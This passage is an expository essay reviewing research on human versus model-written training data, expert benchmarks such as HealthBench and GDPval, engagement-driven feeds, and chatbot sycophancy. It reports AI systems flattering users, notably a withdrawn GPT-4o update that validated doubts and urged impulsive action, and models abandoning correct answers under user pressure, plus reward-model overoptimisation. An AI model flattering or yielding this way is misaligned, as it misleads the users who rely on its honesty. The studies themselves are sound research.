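Models wrote most of the demonstrations for Tülu 3, and all of them for the dataset in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025). That dataset takes 453,889 requests from people's real conversations with chatbots and pairs them with answers written by a large open model. A model trained on it learns from people what they ask for, but another model teaches it how to respond.

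Direct comparisons of human and model answers as training data are harder to interpret. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes two fine-tuned versions of a French-English model, one trained only on human-produced data and the other on a mixture that included synthetic data from ChatGPT. The version trained on human data did worse on certain benchmarks. But much of that data came from fitting templates to older datasets, many of them built for other language tasks, so the lower scores are weak evidence about training on answers that a careful person would write for a chatbot.

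Model answers also have faults as training data. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) accepts that good human answers are costly, since the requests span many fields and each needs an expert. But it argues that a model's answer combines skill at following instructions with facts absorbed during earlier training, and that a student model cannot learn the facts properly by imitation. The paper's method is meant to produce answers that convey mainly the skill. Across nine pairs of teacher and student models, students trained on these answers consistently beat students trained on the teacher's ordinary ones. Both groups learned from synthetic data, so the experiment does not compare model answers with human ones.

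Demonstrations from a modern chatbot are also not independent of comparisons, because developers have usually already trained the chatbot on annotators' preferences. Its answers therefore reflect what those annotators liked. If new annotators then prefer these answers to human ones, the demonstrations and comparisons may agree because both come from annotators' preferences.

### Translation, with software as the judge

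Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, made a similar argument about translation, where imitating human reference translations had long been standard. They used two automatic scorers to compare references in five languages with translations by GPT-4 and by their own smaller model, ALMA. The scorers rate a translation against the source sentence, without using a reference.

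| Direction | Model | Share of model translations scored above the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Into English | ALMA | 60% and 73% |
| Into English | GPT-4 | 54% and 79% |
| Out of English | ALMA | 35% and 42% |
| Out of English | GPT-4 | 38% and 49% |

The two percentages in each row come from the two scorers. Xu and colleagues concluded that human-written references are often worse than the output of good systems, and that training a model only to replicate them may be a mistake.

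The figures for translation into English are misleading, though, because the sentences in the dataset, FLORES-200, were originally in English, and professional translators put them into the other languages. The English "reference" is therefore the original sentence, and the supposed source is the translation. Xu and colleagues give the example of a reference that reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", which they call flawed because it never explains the abbreviation. The Chinese version names Haiti's provisional electoral council, probably because a translator added the name to help Chinese readers. The models' translations of that longer Chinese sentence were bound to look more complete than the English original. For translation out of English, where the references really are human translations, the models' translations scored below the references more often than above them. Even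 so, the scorers rated more than a third of the models' translations above the professional's.

Their training experiment gives better evidence that comparisons add something to imitation. They used the scorers to pick the best and worst of three translations of each sentence, one from the reference, one from GPT-4 and one from ALMA. Training ALMA to imitate the best ones barely changed its average on one scorer when it translated out of English, from 82.66 to 82.42. Training it to favour the best and avoid the worst raised the average to 85.74, apparently because even an excellent example doesn't show a model which nearby mistakes to avoid.

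The same scorers chose the training pairs and marked the results, so the model may have learned to produce whatever they score highly. Xu and colleagues checked by asking four bilingual people to rate translations of 400 Chinese sentences. The average rating rose from 4.86 out of 6 before training to 5.16 after. That supports the training method, but nobody asked the raters to compare a model's translation with a human one.

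### Length, format and tone

The annotators may be at fault. If they prefer longer or more confident text regardless of its content, a model trained on their comparisons will learn to produce it, and they will choose its text over that of human writers who didn't know about this preference.

Length is the easiest of these biases to measure. The comparison-trained models in the Reddit study wrote longer summaries than the posters did, within a limit of 48 tokens (roughly 36 words). Stiennon and colleagues fitted a formula that predicted the labelers' choices from each summary's source and the difference in length, then used it to estimate the choices for summaries of equal length. They estimated that labelers would have chosen the best model's summaries over the human ones about 65% of the time, down from about 70%. Most of the preference over human summaries therefore remained, but length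 accounted for about a third of that model's lead over the imitation model of the same size.

A reward model can exaggerate the bias toward longer text. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits to improve summaries. When an edit also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 63% of the time. Training a model heavily on the reward model's scores amplifies such errors. In one experiment the summaries improved at first but got worse with further training, until the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries people liked less.

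A preference that looks suspicious can be reasonable, as it was with news articles. Labelers rated the first three sentences of an article at 6.23 out of 7 on average, and the human-written reference summary at only 5.54. Adjusting for length reduced the first figure to 5.68. Stiennon and colleagues then examined 20 cases in which labelers had strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information not in the article. The references were highlights from news websites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. The labelers were right about their quality as summaries, though the writers had not quite meant them as summaries.

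The researchers also partly shaped the labelers' preferences. In an earlier project, labelers had favoured summaries that copied sentences from the original, but the researchers running it thought these summaries were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their labelers, gave them regular feedback and dismissed the weakest. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with one another. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain the labelers' preferences, but the comparisons show what they preferred after being taught what to look for.

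Chatbot Arena's operators, who run a public site that ranks models by votes, reported in 2024 that length influenced votes far more than headings, lists or bold type did, and that adjusting for all of these changed the ranking of several models. Every vote compares two models, so the analysis doesn't measure how much formatting helps a model against a human writer.

Confidence may be a more serious problem because it can hide mistakes. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that annotators noticed fewer factual errors in answers with an assertive tone. Nakano and colleagues worried that WebGPT's citations made its answers look more authoritative than they deserved. They asked contractors to check whether a claim had a source behind it, not to research independently whether it was true, and they acknowledged that this rewards a model for picking whichever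 sources contractors will find convincing. Contractors also had trouble spotting subtle fabrications. Citations alone can't explain why WebGPT beat its demonstrators, whose answers also had citations. The researchers removed citations before the comparison with Reddit.

WebGPT also usually accepted the assumptions in a question. A judge who shares those assumptions has little reason to object, and in chatbots the same tendency can become flattery. None of these comparisons of human and model text adjusts for tone or agreement as Stiennon and colleagues did for length, so nobody knows how much of the preference would remain after such an adjustment.

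### Readers who can write

If poor judgement explains the preference for model text, people with better judgement should not share it. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested this with literary prose. Graduates of leading American creative-writing programmes and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Then 28 people with creative-writing degrees and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages without being told which was which. The group of 28 included the writers themselves, who never judged their own passages.

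In the first round, the models worked from instructions and a few examples. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The paper reports the results mainly as odds ratios, which work out at approximately these shares of choices in favour of the AI passage:

| Readers | Question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Better writing | 27% | 58% |
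| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Better writing | 57% | 70% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

The first round supports the suspicion about untrained judges. General readers thought the prompted models wrote better, while trained fiction writers clearly preferred the work of their peers. The writers also agreed with each other far more about quality, scoring 0.41 against the general readers' 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A developer who hired only general readers would have concluded that the models wrote better than trained authors.

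But the trained readers may not have been judging quality alone. The more confidently a detection program identified a passage as machine-written, the less they liked it, and clichés explained about 16% of that effect. They may have disliked the clichés as bad writing, or recognised the passages as AI and marked them down for it. After fine-tuning, the detector caught only 3% of the AI passages, down from 97% with prompting alone, and the trained readers narrowly preferred the AI's writing. However, the human writers' task was slightly artificial, because they had to imitate another author instead of writing at their best in their own voice.

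The second round also complicates the case against demonstrations, because fine-tuning on an author's books is imitation. The model beat the trained writers by imitating better writers, and the researchers added no new comparisons. Meta's researchers were right that a model's teachers limit what it can learn by imitation, but the limit is much higher with a Nobel laureate as the teacher than with an hourly annotator.

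Chakrabarty and colleagues never showed writers their own passages. This kept pride of authorship out of the results, but it also meant they could not test whether a writer would prefer the machine's version to her own. Such a test would require something like the disguised replays in the driving studies. Each annotator would write an answer and, some weeks later, compare it with a model's answer to the same question. Disguising her answer would be harder than disguising a drive, because rewording the answer changes what she is supposed to judge, while changing the scenery leaves the driving intact.

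## Professionals' own work against model work, judged by their peers

Annotators who preferred model text were often comparing it with summaries by unpaid Reddit users or answers by hourly contractors. Comparing model work with experts' work is a harder test, because if a physician's or lawyer's peers still prefer the model's work, the human writer's lack of skill is a less obvious explanation. OpenAI published two such comparisons in 2025, HealthBench in May and GDPval in September.

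### Physicians' answers on physicians' criteria

HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations about health, each ending in a message that needs a reply. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and selected the conversations for difficulty, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Physicians wrote a checklist of about ten criteria for each conversation, 48,562 in total. According to TechRound, an answer can earn up to 10 points on each criterion and loses points for misleading advice, and the total is converted to a score between 0 and 1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the answers.

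OpenAI also had physicians answer the conversations, either from scratch or by improving a model's draft. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians could improve drafts by the September 2024 models, but scored lowest, below those drafts, when they wrote unaided. It also reports that by April 2025 physicians could no longer improve the models' drafts, and GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored them without any editing. National Law Review's *HealthBench* reports the same results for the unaided answers and for the edits to older models' drafts.

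An edit is both a judgment and a demonstration, as the corrections to robot arms were. The physicians' edits to the 2024 models' drafts show that they knew things those models had missed. But when the physicians wrote without a draft, they scored lower than the same models, so lack of medical knowledge can't be the whole reason for their low scores.

The grader is a weak point because GPT-4.1 was marking its own answers against the physicians'. The Decoder reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, but a grader can match physicians that well on average and still favour answers in its own style. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports some sign of this in an automated grader based on GPT-5, which agreed less with human experts when it marked the work of strong OpenAI models.

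### When an expert stops writing

Suppose a father writes that his two-year-old has had a mild fever since the morning but is playing and drinking normally. A physician writing criteria for the ideal reply might give 10 points for the warning signs that need urgent care, 8 for when to see a doctor if the fever lasts, 6 for the safe use of fever medicine, 4 for fluids and 2 for how to take a temperature. Another physician, answering him between patients, might cover only the first two in three sentences. She would score 18 out of 30, or 0.6, while a model that covered all five would score 1.

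She may have left out the other three because she didn't think of them, or because she judged that this father didn't need them. The score is 0.6 either way. Every item takes her time to write and him time to read, and the child is already drinking. An item takes seconds to add to a checklist and a model can easily satisfy it, but a working physician has to decide each time whether to include it. Physicians could therefore score well below criteria written by other physicians even if they all stopped at the right point. Effort matters here, as it did with the dirty pans, but in this case stopping early may be part of doing the job well.

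The experiment with drafts gives this explanation some support. A draft removes most of the effort, because the items a physician might have skipped are already on the page, and in 2024 physicians did far better relative to the models when they had one. But a draft can also remind a physician of something she forgot, in which case the omission was a lapse rather than a sensible way to save effort. The 2025 result doesn't help decide between these two explanations. A physician may fail to improve a newer draft because she has nothing to add, or because she cuts material that the criteria reward.

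The physicians' low scores are probably not just a penalty for brevity, since some HealthBench criteria don't favour longer answers. Bad advice loses points, and the benchmark also tests whether a reply asks for missing information. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that models remained unreliable at this and at handling emergencies, and that their worst-case performance was a third below their average. The reported results also don't show whether any individual physician failed to meet her own standard, because they compare physicians as a group with criteria that physicians wrote as a group.

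### Deliverables compared blind

GDPval has other experts judge which piece of work is better instead of using a checklist. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI recruited professionals from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP, including nurses, lawyers, mechanical engineers and film editors. The professionals averaged 14 years of experience, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the work a professional produced for it, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the main comparisons use a public subset of 220.

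The paper says the average task takes seven hours of work, but its summary table for the public subset lists a mean of 9.5 hours and a median of five. A few very long tasks pull the mean up. The professionals estimated their own hours, though reviewers checked the estimates.

Graders from the same occupation saw the request and files, ranked the unlabelled deliverables and justified their ranking. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Style could still reveal the source of a deliverable, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two graders of the same work agreed 71% of the time, compared with a little over half the time if they had guessed.

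The best model at launch was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time, so they preferred the professional's work more than half the time. Because ties count for the model, a model that tied on every task would score 100%, and a score of 50% is not quite parity.

OpenAI ran o3 on both HealthBench and GDPval. o3 outscored physicians on HealthBench's criteria, but GDPval's graders rated its work above the professional's only 35.2% of the time. The tasks are too different for a controlled comparison, because GDPval asks for spreadsheets and slides as well as text. Still, one would expect this pattern if checklists reward completeness more than experts do when judging a whole piece of work.

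### What graders rewarded and punished

Claude did best on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy, which included following instructions and calculating correctly. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' justifications and found that models most often lost because they had not fully followed the instructions, which was also the main reason Claude, Gemini and Grok each lost. Gemini and Grok often failed to supply promised files, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format.

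GPT-5 followed instructions best and lost mainly on formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. The researchers then gave it a general prompt that told it, among other things, to turn its files into images and look at them before submitting. The black squares disappeared, the share of badly formatted PowerPoint files fell to 64%, and graders preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. The gain came from checking, which GPT-5 could already do but mostly hadn't done, so a model's work, like a professional's, can fall short of what it is able to produce.

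A ranking shows which deliverable is better but not by how much, the same loss of information that hurt the Atari agents in Private Eye. To recover some of that information, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost. The experts judged the work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of ratings. Roughly 3% of all ratings were catastrophic, a category that includes a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. In another 23%, the new expert thought the model's version was better. Most of the rest were acceptable but weaker than the professional's. A client might happily accept many of these deliverables, but a single catastrophic one could outweigh many wins.

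The researchers didn't have professionals edit the models' work, but they did estimate how much time a draft would save. In their simplest scenario, a professional reviews one draft and does the whole task herself if the draft isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × time to do the task herself

On the public tasks, reviewing the model's output took 109 minutes on average and doing the work took 404. GPT-4o had a win rate of 12.5%, so a professional who reviewed its output and redid the work whenever it fell short would spend about 109 + 0.875 × 404 = 463 minutes per task, more than doing the work without the model. With GPT-5, which had a win rate of 39.0%, the total would be about 355 minutes. Neither total includes the model's own time, which is short, or the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

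### The figures since launch

The models' results improved quickly. In Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' 2026 conference poster on *GDPval*, the top model won or tied roughly 74% of comparisons. By April 2026, the best score was 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

| Published | Model | Rated better than or as good as the professional's work |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
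| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

In the April results, graders strictly preferred the professional's work to GPT-5.5's 15.1% of the time. These appear to be the latest published results that compare models with professionals. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead listed Elo ratings on GDPval-AA v2, which rank the models against one another. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported results from an internal GDPval v2, built from longer projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, but this does not show how either model compares with a professional.

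### Whether the professionals were trying to win

Even when graders compare whole deliverables, the result still depends partly on when the expert stopped working. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), some deliverables are real work products and others are made to resemble them. An accountant stops improving a real spreadsheet once her manager can use it, because another day on the layout would cost a day's pay. A grader doesn't bear that cost and can prefer the more polished version. Peers can therefore prefer a model's spreadsheet without thinking that the accountant should have worked longer on hers.

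This account explains polish better than it explains mistakes. Reviewers also examined each task about five times on average and sent it back for revision, which makes careless human work less likely. The professionals had written the requests themselves, so they knew exactly what they meant, which gave them an advantage over models that had only the text and the files.

The professionals also wrote scoring rubrics for the tasks. Scoring each person's deliverable on their own rubric would come close to showing whether experts fall short of the standard they describe. GDPval's headline figures, however, come from comparisons made by other experts, so they show that one expert preferred a model's work to another expert's. They don't show whether the professional who did the work would have agreed. She might have pointed to something in her version that only a person who knew the client would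 value.

### Evidence from outside OpenAI

Both benchmarks come from a company that sells some of the models, and independent evidence is thin. Favouritism is unlikely to explain the launch results of GDPval, which put a competitor's model first. A more serious concern is that developers can train for the test. OpenAI trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether its GDPval performance would improve, and it did. Anyone can get the requests and reference files for the 220 public tasks, and the professionals' deliverables have presumably not changed since 2025. Some of the later gains could therefore come from models learning what this kind of grader likes, including the 70.9% win rate that Arora (2025) examined in *GDPVAL*, a hands-on review of sample tasks.

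GDPval's requests are also unusually complete. Finding out what a client needs is a large part of many professional jobs, but these requests already contain most of that information. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. On the full requests, GPT-5 did better on tasks under two hours than on longer ones.

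In November 2026, the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test that restores some of this work. It covers 11 fields and gives an agent up to eight hours per task. In finance, for instance, the agent has to find what it needs among thousands of files. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks, and every model scored zero in law, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in some fields, but it did not name law as one of them. The ranking compares models only with each other, so it doesn't show how many of the legal tasks a lawyer would finish in the same eight hours.

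## What people click and what they say they want, on feeds and in chatbots

Unlike the professionals in GDPval, who knew that somebody would judge their work, people who scroll through a feed or return to a chatbot usually aren't trying to show anyone anything. Companies treat this ordinary use as a demonstration anyway. A ranking algorithm learns what people open, share and linger on, and shows them more of it. To collect judgements as well, companies run surveys or add rating buttons. Skill matters much less here than it did with robot arms or legal briefs, because anyone who can click on a thriller can click on a documentary. The same person often does the clicking and answers the survey, which makes conflicts within one person easier to find.

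### Films that wait on the shelf

An early example is *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009), which studied customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented out DVDs by post. Customers paid a flat monthly fee to keep three films at a time, with no late fees. Each customer kept an ordered list of films she wanted, and whenever she returned one, the company posted the next on the list. She therefore chose between the same films twice, first when she ordered her list by judging what to watch some days later, and again when she actually picked up a disc in the evening.

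The researchers expected the two choices to differ for films that people feel they should watch. They had 145 American volunteers rate films both as a "should" (long-term benefit) and as a "want" (immediate enjoyment), and subtracted the second rating from the first. Five hundred of these films were in the Quickflix library, and the researchers used a formula based on genre, age and other features to extend the scores to all 17,258 titles. Documentaries scored high, and comedies and horror films scored low.

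Milkman and colleagues studied 4,474 customers who rented 101,545 films over four months in 2006. The same customer kept a film about 2% longer for each standard deviation increase in its "should" score. At that rate, a customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. Among 11,964 pairs of films rented one after the other, customers returned the second film first in 13.3% of pairs when the first was more of a "should" film, and in 11.3% when it was less of one.

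These effects are small, and most reversals must have had other causes. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because customers had sometimes already watched the first film when the second arrived, and so could not reverse the order. The scores also came from volunteers who were strangers to the customers, and a customer who loves military history may want *Kokoda Frontline* tonight, whatever the volunteers thought of it.

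Milkman and colleagues explain the delays by present bias, the tendency to give immediate enjoyment extra weight when a choice takes effect now. Another explanation is that customers sensibly keep a serious film for the rare evening when they are in the mood for it. The researchers reply that a sensible habit should not fade with practice, yet the extra time that customers kept "should" films shrank by more than a third for each standard deviation increase in rental experience. They also asked 121 people who had returned films out of order why they did it. About 65% said the other film was more appealing when the time came, but 31% said they were saving the serious one for the right mood, so the second explanation is probably true of some customers.

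A company that learned from the lists would recommend more documentaries than one that learned from what people watched first. The lists may be aspirational, or people may be too tired in the evening to concentrate on a documentary. The rental records can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Twitter's feed, rated by its readers

A social feed's algorithm learns mostly from behaviour, because users don't give it a list of what they want to see, as they might with films. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a person would retweet a tweet, reply to it or spend at least two minutes on it. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues checked whether people wanted to see the tweets the algorithm chose.

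The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user and covered the screen so that nobody could read them in advance. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. This chronological feed served as the baseline because it already reflected users' choices of whom to follow.

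Participants then read all the tweets in random order. For each one, they rated the emotions its author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged the tweet's leaning, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how it made them feel about each side. The table shows how the tweets the algorithm chose differed from those in the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

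| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wanted to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a gap of 0.47 would mean that a random tweet from the algorithm's feed was angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time. The algorithm's tweets were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents (+0.24) and left readers feeling worse about those opponents (−0.17). But readers also felt slightly happier reading the algorithm's tweets (+0.12).

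Overall, people slightly preferred what the algorithm chose. The conflict appears in political tweets, where people preferred the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so Milli and colleagues concluded that the algorithm matches people's behavior better than their stated preferences.

The participants rated their own feeds, but the study didn't record what they clicked. The behavioural signal was Twitter's prediction of what each person would engage with, and the finding about time spent came from other users. Some of the gap could therefore come from bad predictions, and some from what counts as engagement. A person who replies to an infuriating tweet to say it's wrong isn't asking for more tweets like it, but an algorithm that ranks by predicted replies will show them more.

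### The cost of ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues next built a feed from people's stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if its reader wanted to see more like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and −1 if the reader did not want more, then took each person's ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed was happier than the algorithm's and less angry, sad, anxious and partisan. It also contained less political hostility.

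The feed people had asked for was calmer, but almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents. Compared with Twitter's algorithm, it showed less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other, and it didn't significantly change how readers felt about either side.

The one-sidedness may be partly an artefact of which tweets were available. The researchers had only about twenty per person to choose from, and half of those had been selected for engagement. Readers might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if there had been any. When readers had no preference between two tweets, the researchers also tried ranking the less hostile one higher instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostility towards opponents without giving readers more of their own side. It brings in a value the readers had not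 expressed, but only to break ties.

Participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey, and more of them were Democrats (56% versus 43%), so the size of these effects might differ among Twitter users as a whole. Rating twenty tweets in a row also differs from normal use, in which people scroll past most tweets.

### How more use can mean less value

People can spend longer on a feed and get less out of it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how, using a model in which each user has two selves. The paper compares a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. The host sees the bowl empty and refills it, while a guest who can't stop eating hopes somebody will take it away. Likewise, the platform in the model wants its users to be happy but can observe only how long they stay.

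After each item, the impulsive self is hooked with probability p, and the user goes on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while it is interested, and after each item it remains interested with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Once the reflective self has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it but still cost W. This gives two formulas:

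expected items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that the reflective self wants, and the second covers the overrun. If the expected value is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9. The reflective self wants ten items on average and gains 0.5 from each. The table shows what happens as the platform chooses more tempting content and nothing else changes.

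| Chance that an item hooks the user (p) | Items per visit | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five in six) | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | None, because the user stays away | 0 |

The platform records longer and longer visits until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only p changes, visits are longest exactly when the user gets nothing from them.

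A longer visit can also be better for the user. If the platform instead raised q to about 0.93 and left p at 0, the user would again see 14 items on average, but the visit would be worth 7 instead of 1. Because the average visit length is the same in both cases, the platform can't distinguish them by collecting more visits. Tempting content can benefit the user too. If it raised p to 0.5 and v to 1.7, the visit would grow to 11 items and be worth 6, more than the original 5.

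The model relies on users knowing roughly what a visit is worth to them. Someone who underestimated her own overrun might still open the app when p is 0.9, see 19 items and end up 4 worse off than if she had stayed away. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. Whether those preferences should take priority is a separate question.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

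Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so companies can ask users to judge every answer. These ratings don't necessarily avoid the trouble with clicks, even though the user has to say whether the answer was good. In April 2025, they helped produce a model that OpenAI had to withdraw.

On 24 April, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with people and flatter them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

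OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, and the GPT‑4o update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including some to memory and the freshness of the data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also acknowledged that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers. The ratings were one suspected cause among several, and OpenAI published no experiment that isolated their effect. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

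OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before releasing it. Such tests track ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The results were favourable, but some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the user results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

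The withdrawal shows that both clicks and quick judgements can favour a model that its maker soon regrets releasing. It doesn't show that individual users were in conflict with themselves, because the users who liked the update in the test were not the experts who had doubts. We don't know whether any of those users later changed their minds.

A thumbs-up also has the weakness of any judgement made in isolation. Like Hsee's shoppers who saw only one dictionary, a user who reads only one warm reply may not notice that it leaves out criticism a franker reply would have included.

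### Flattering answers in controlled studies

The best-known experiments on this question are about personal disputes and appear in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). In one, 804 people imagined they had written a post on a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong, and participants read an AI answer that either supported the writer or agreed with the forum. In the other experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either flattering or not.

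In the live conversations, people who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 2.04 and 1.45 points. People may have been less willing to apologise partly because the flattering answers mentioned the other person less often. Yet in both experiments people rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again.

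The imagined disputes give clearer evidence of whether the flattery served these people worse, because the forum's verdict provides an outside opinion. In the real conflicts, the researchers knew only one side of the story, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether anyone apologised. Each person saw only one of the two versions, so the ratings compare groups and don't show anyone choosing flattery over frankness. The later version of the work, published in *Science* by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 people in all, with results in the same direction.

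*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes another experiment, in which 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. Of these, 54.6% picked the flattering one, where a third would be expected by chance, even though they had tried the alternatives. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging assistant more often said that theirs was the most objective.

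Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of one model that differed in how much they agreed with the user. One was told to put accuracy first, one to be gently supportive and one to agree with the user almost regardless of what they said, while an ordinary version had no special instructions. On factual questions where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most agreeable version 8.7%. In two further studies, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and 198 people each used one for feedback on their e-mails.

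People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary version. But there is little sign that the agreeable versions harmed these users. The final e-mails were about equally good in all four groups, and people changed their opinions at similar rates. The policy questions had no right answer, and a model that gives up a correct fact under pressure can still give sound advice on a complaint about headphones.

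### How much flattery people like

A larger experiment, reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, provides evidence against the most pessimistic reading. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that included investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning. Before deciding, some then chatted with an ordinary AI model, some chatted with a version instructed to be more sycophantic, and the rest didn't chat at all.

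The ordinary model favoured people's initial leanings, offering 63% more arguments for them than against, but talking to it moved people away from those leanings on average. The gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, and answers to questions with a correct solution became more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann think the model gave people enough useful information to outweigh the flattery. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had predicted that the AI would push people further in the direction they already leaned.

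Cheng and colleagues compared flattering advice with franker advice, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann also included people who got no advice. Both findings can be true, because advice from an agreeable chatbot may be worse than frank advice but still better than none, at least for investment decisions. A quarrel is different, because the chatbot gets only one side of the story and has few facts to add.

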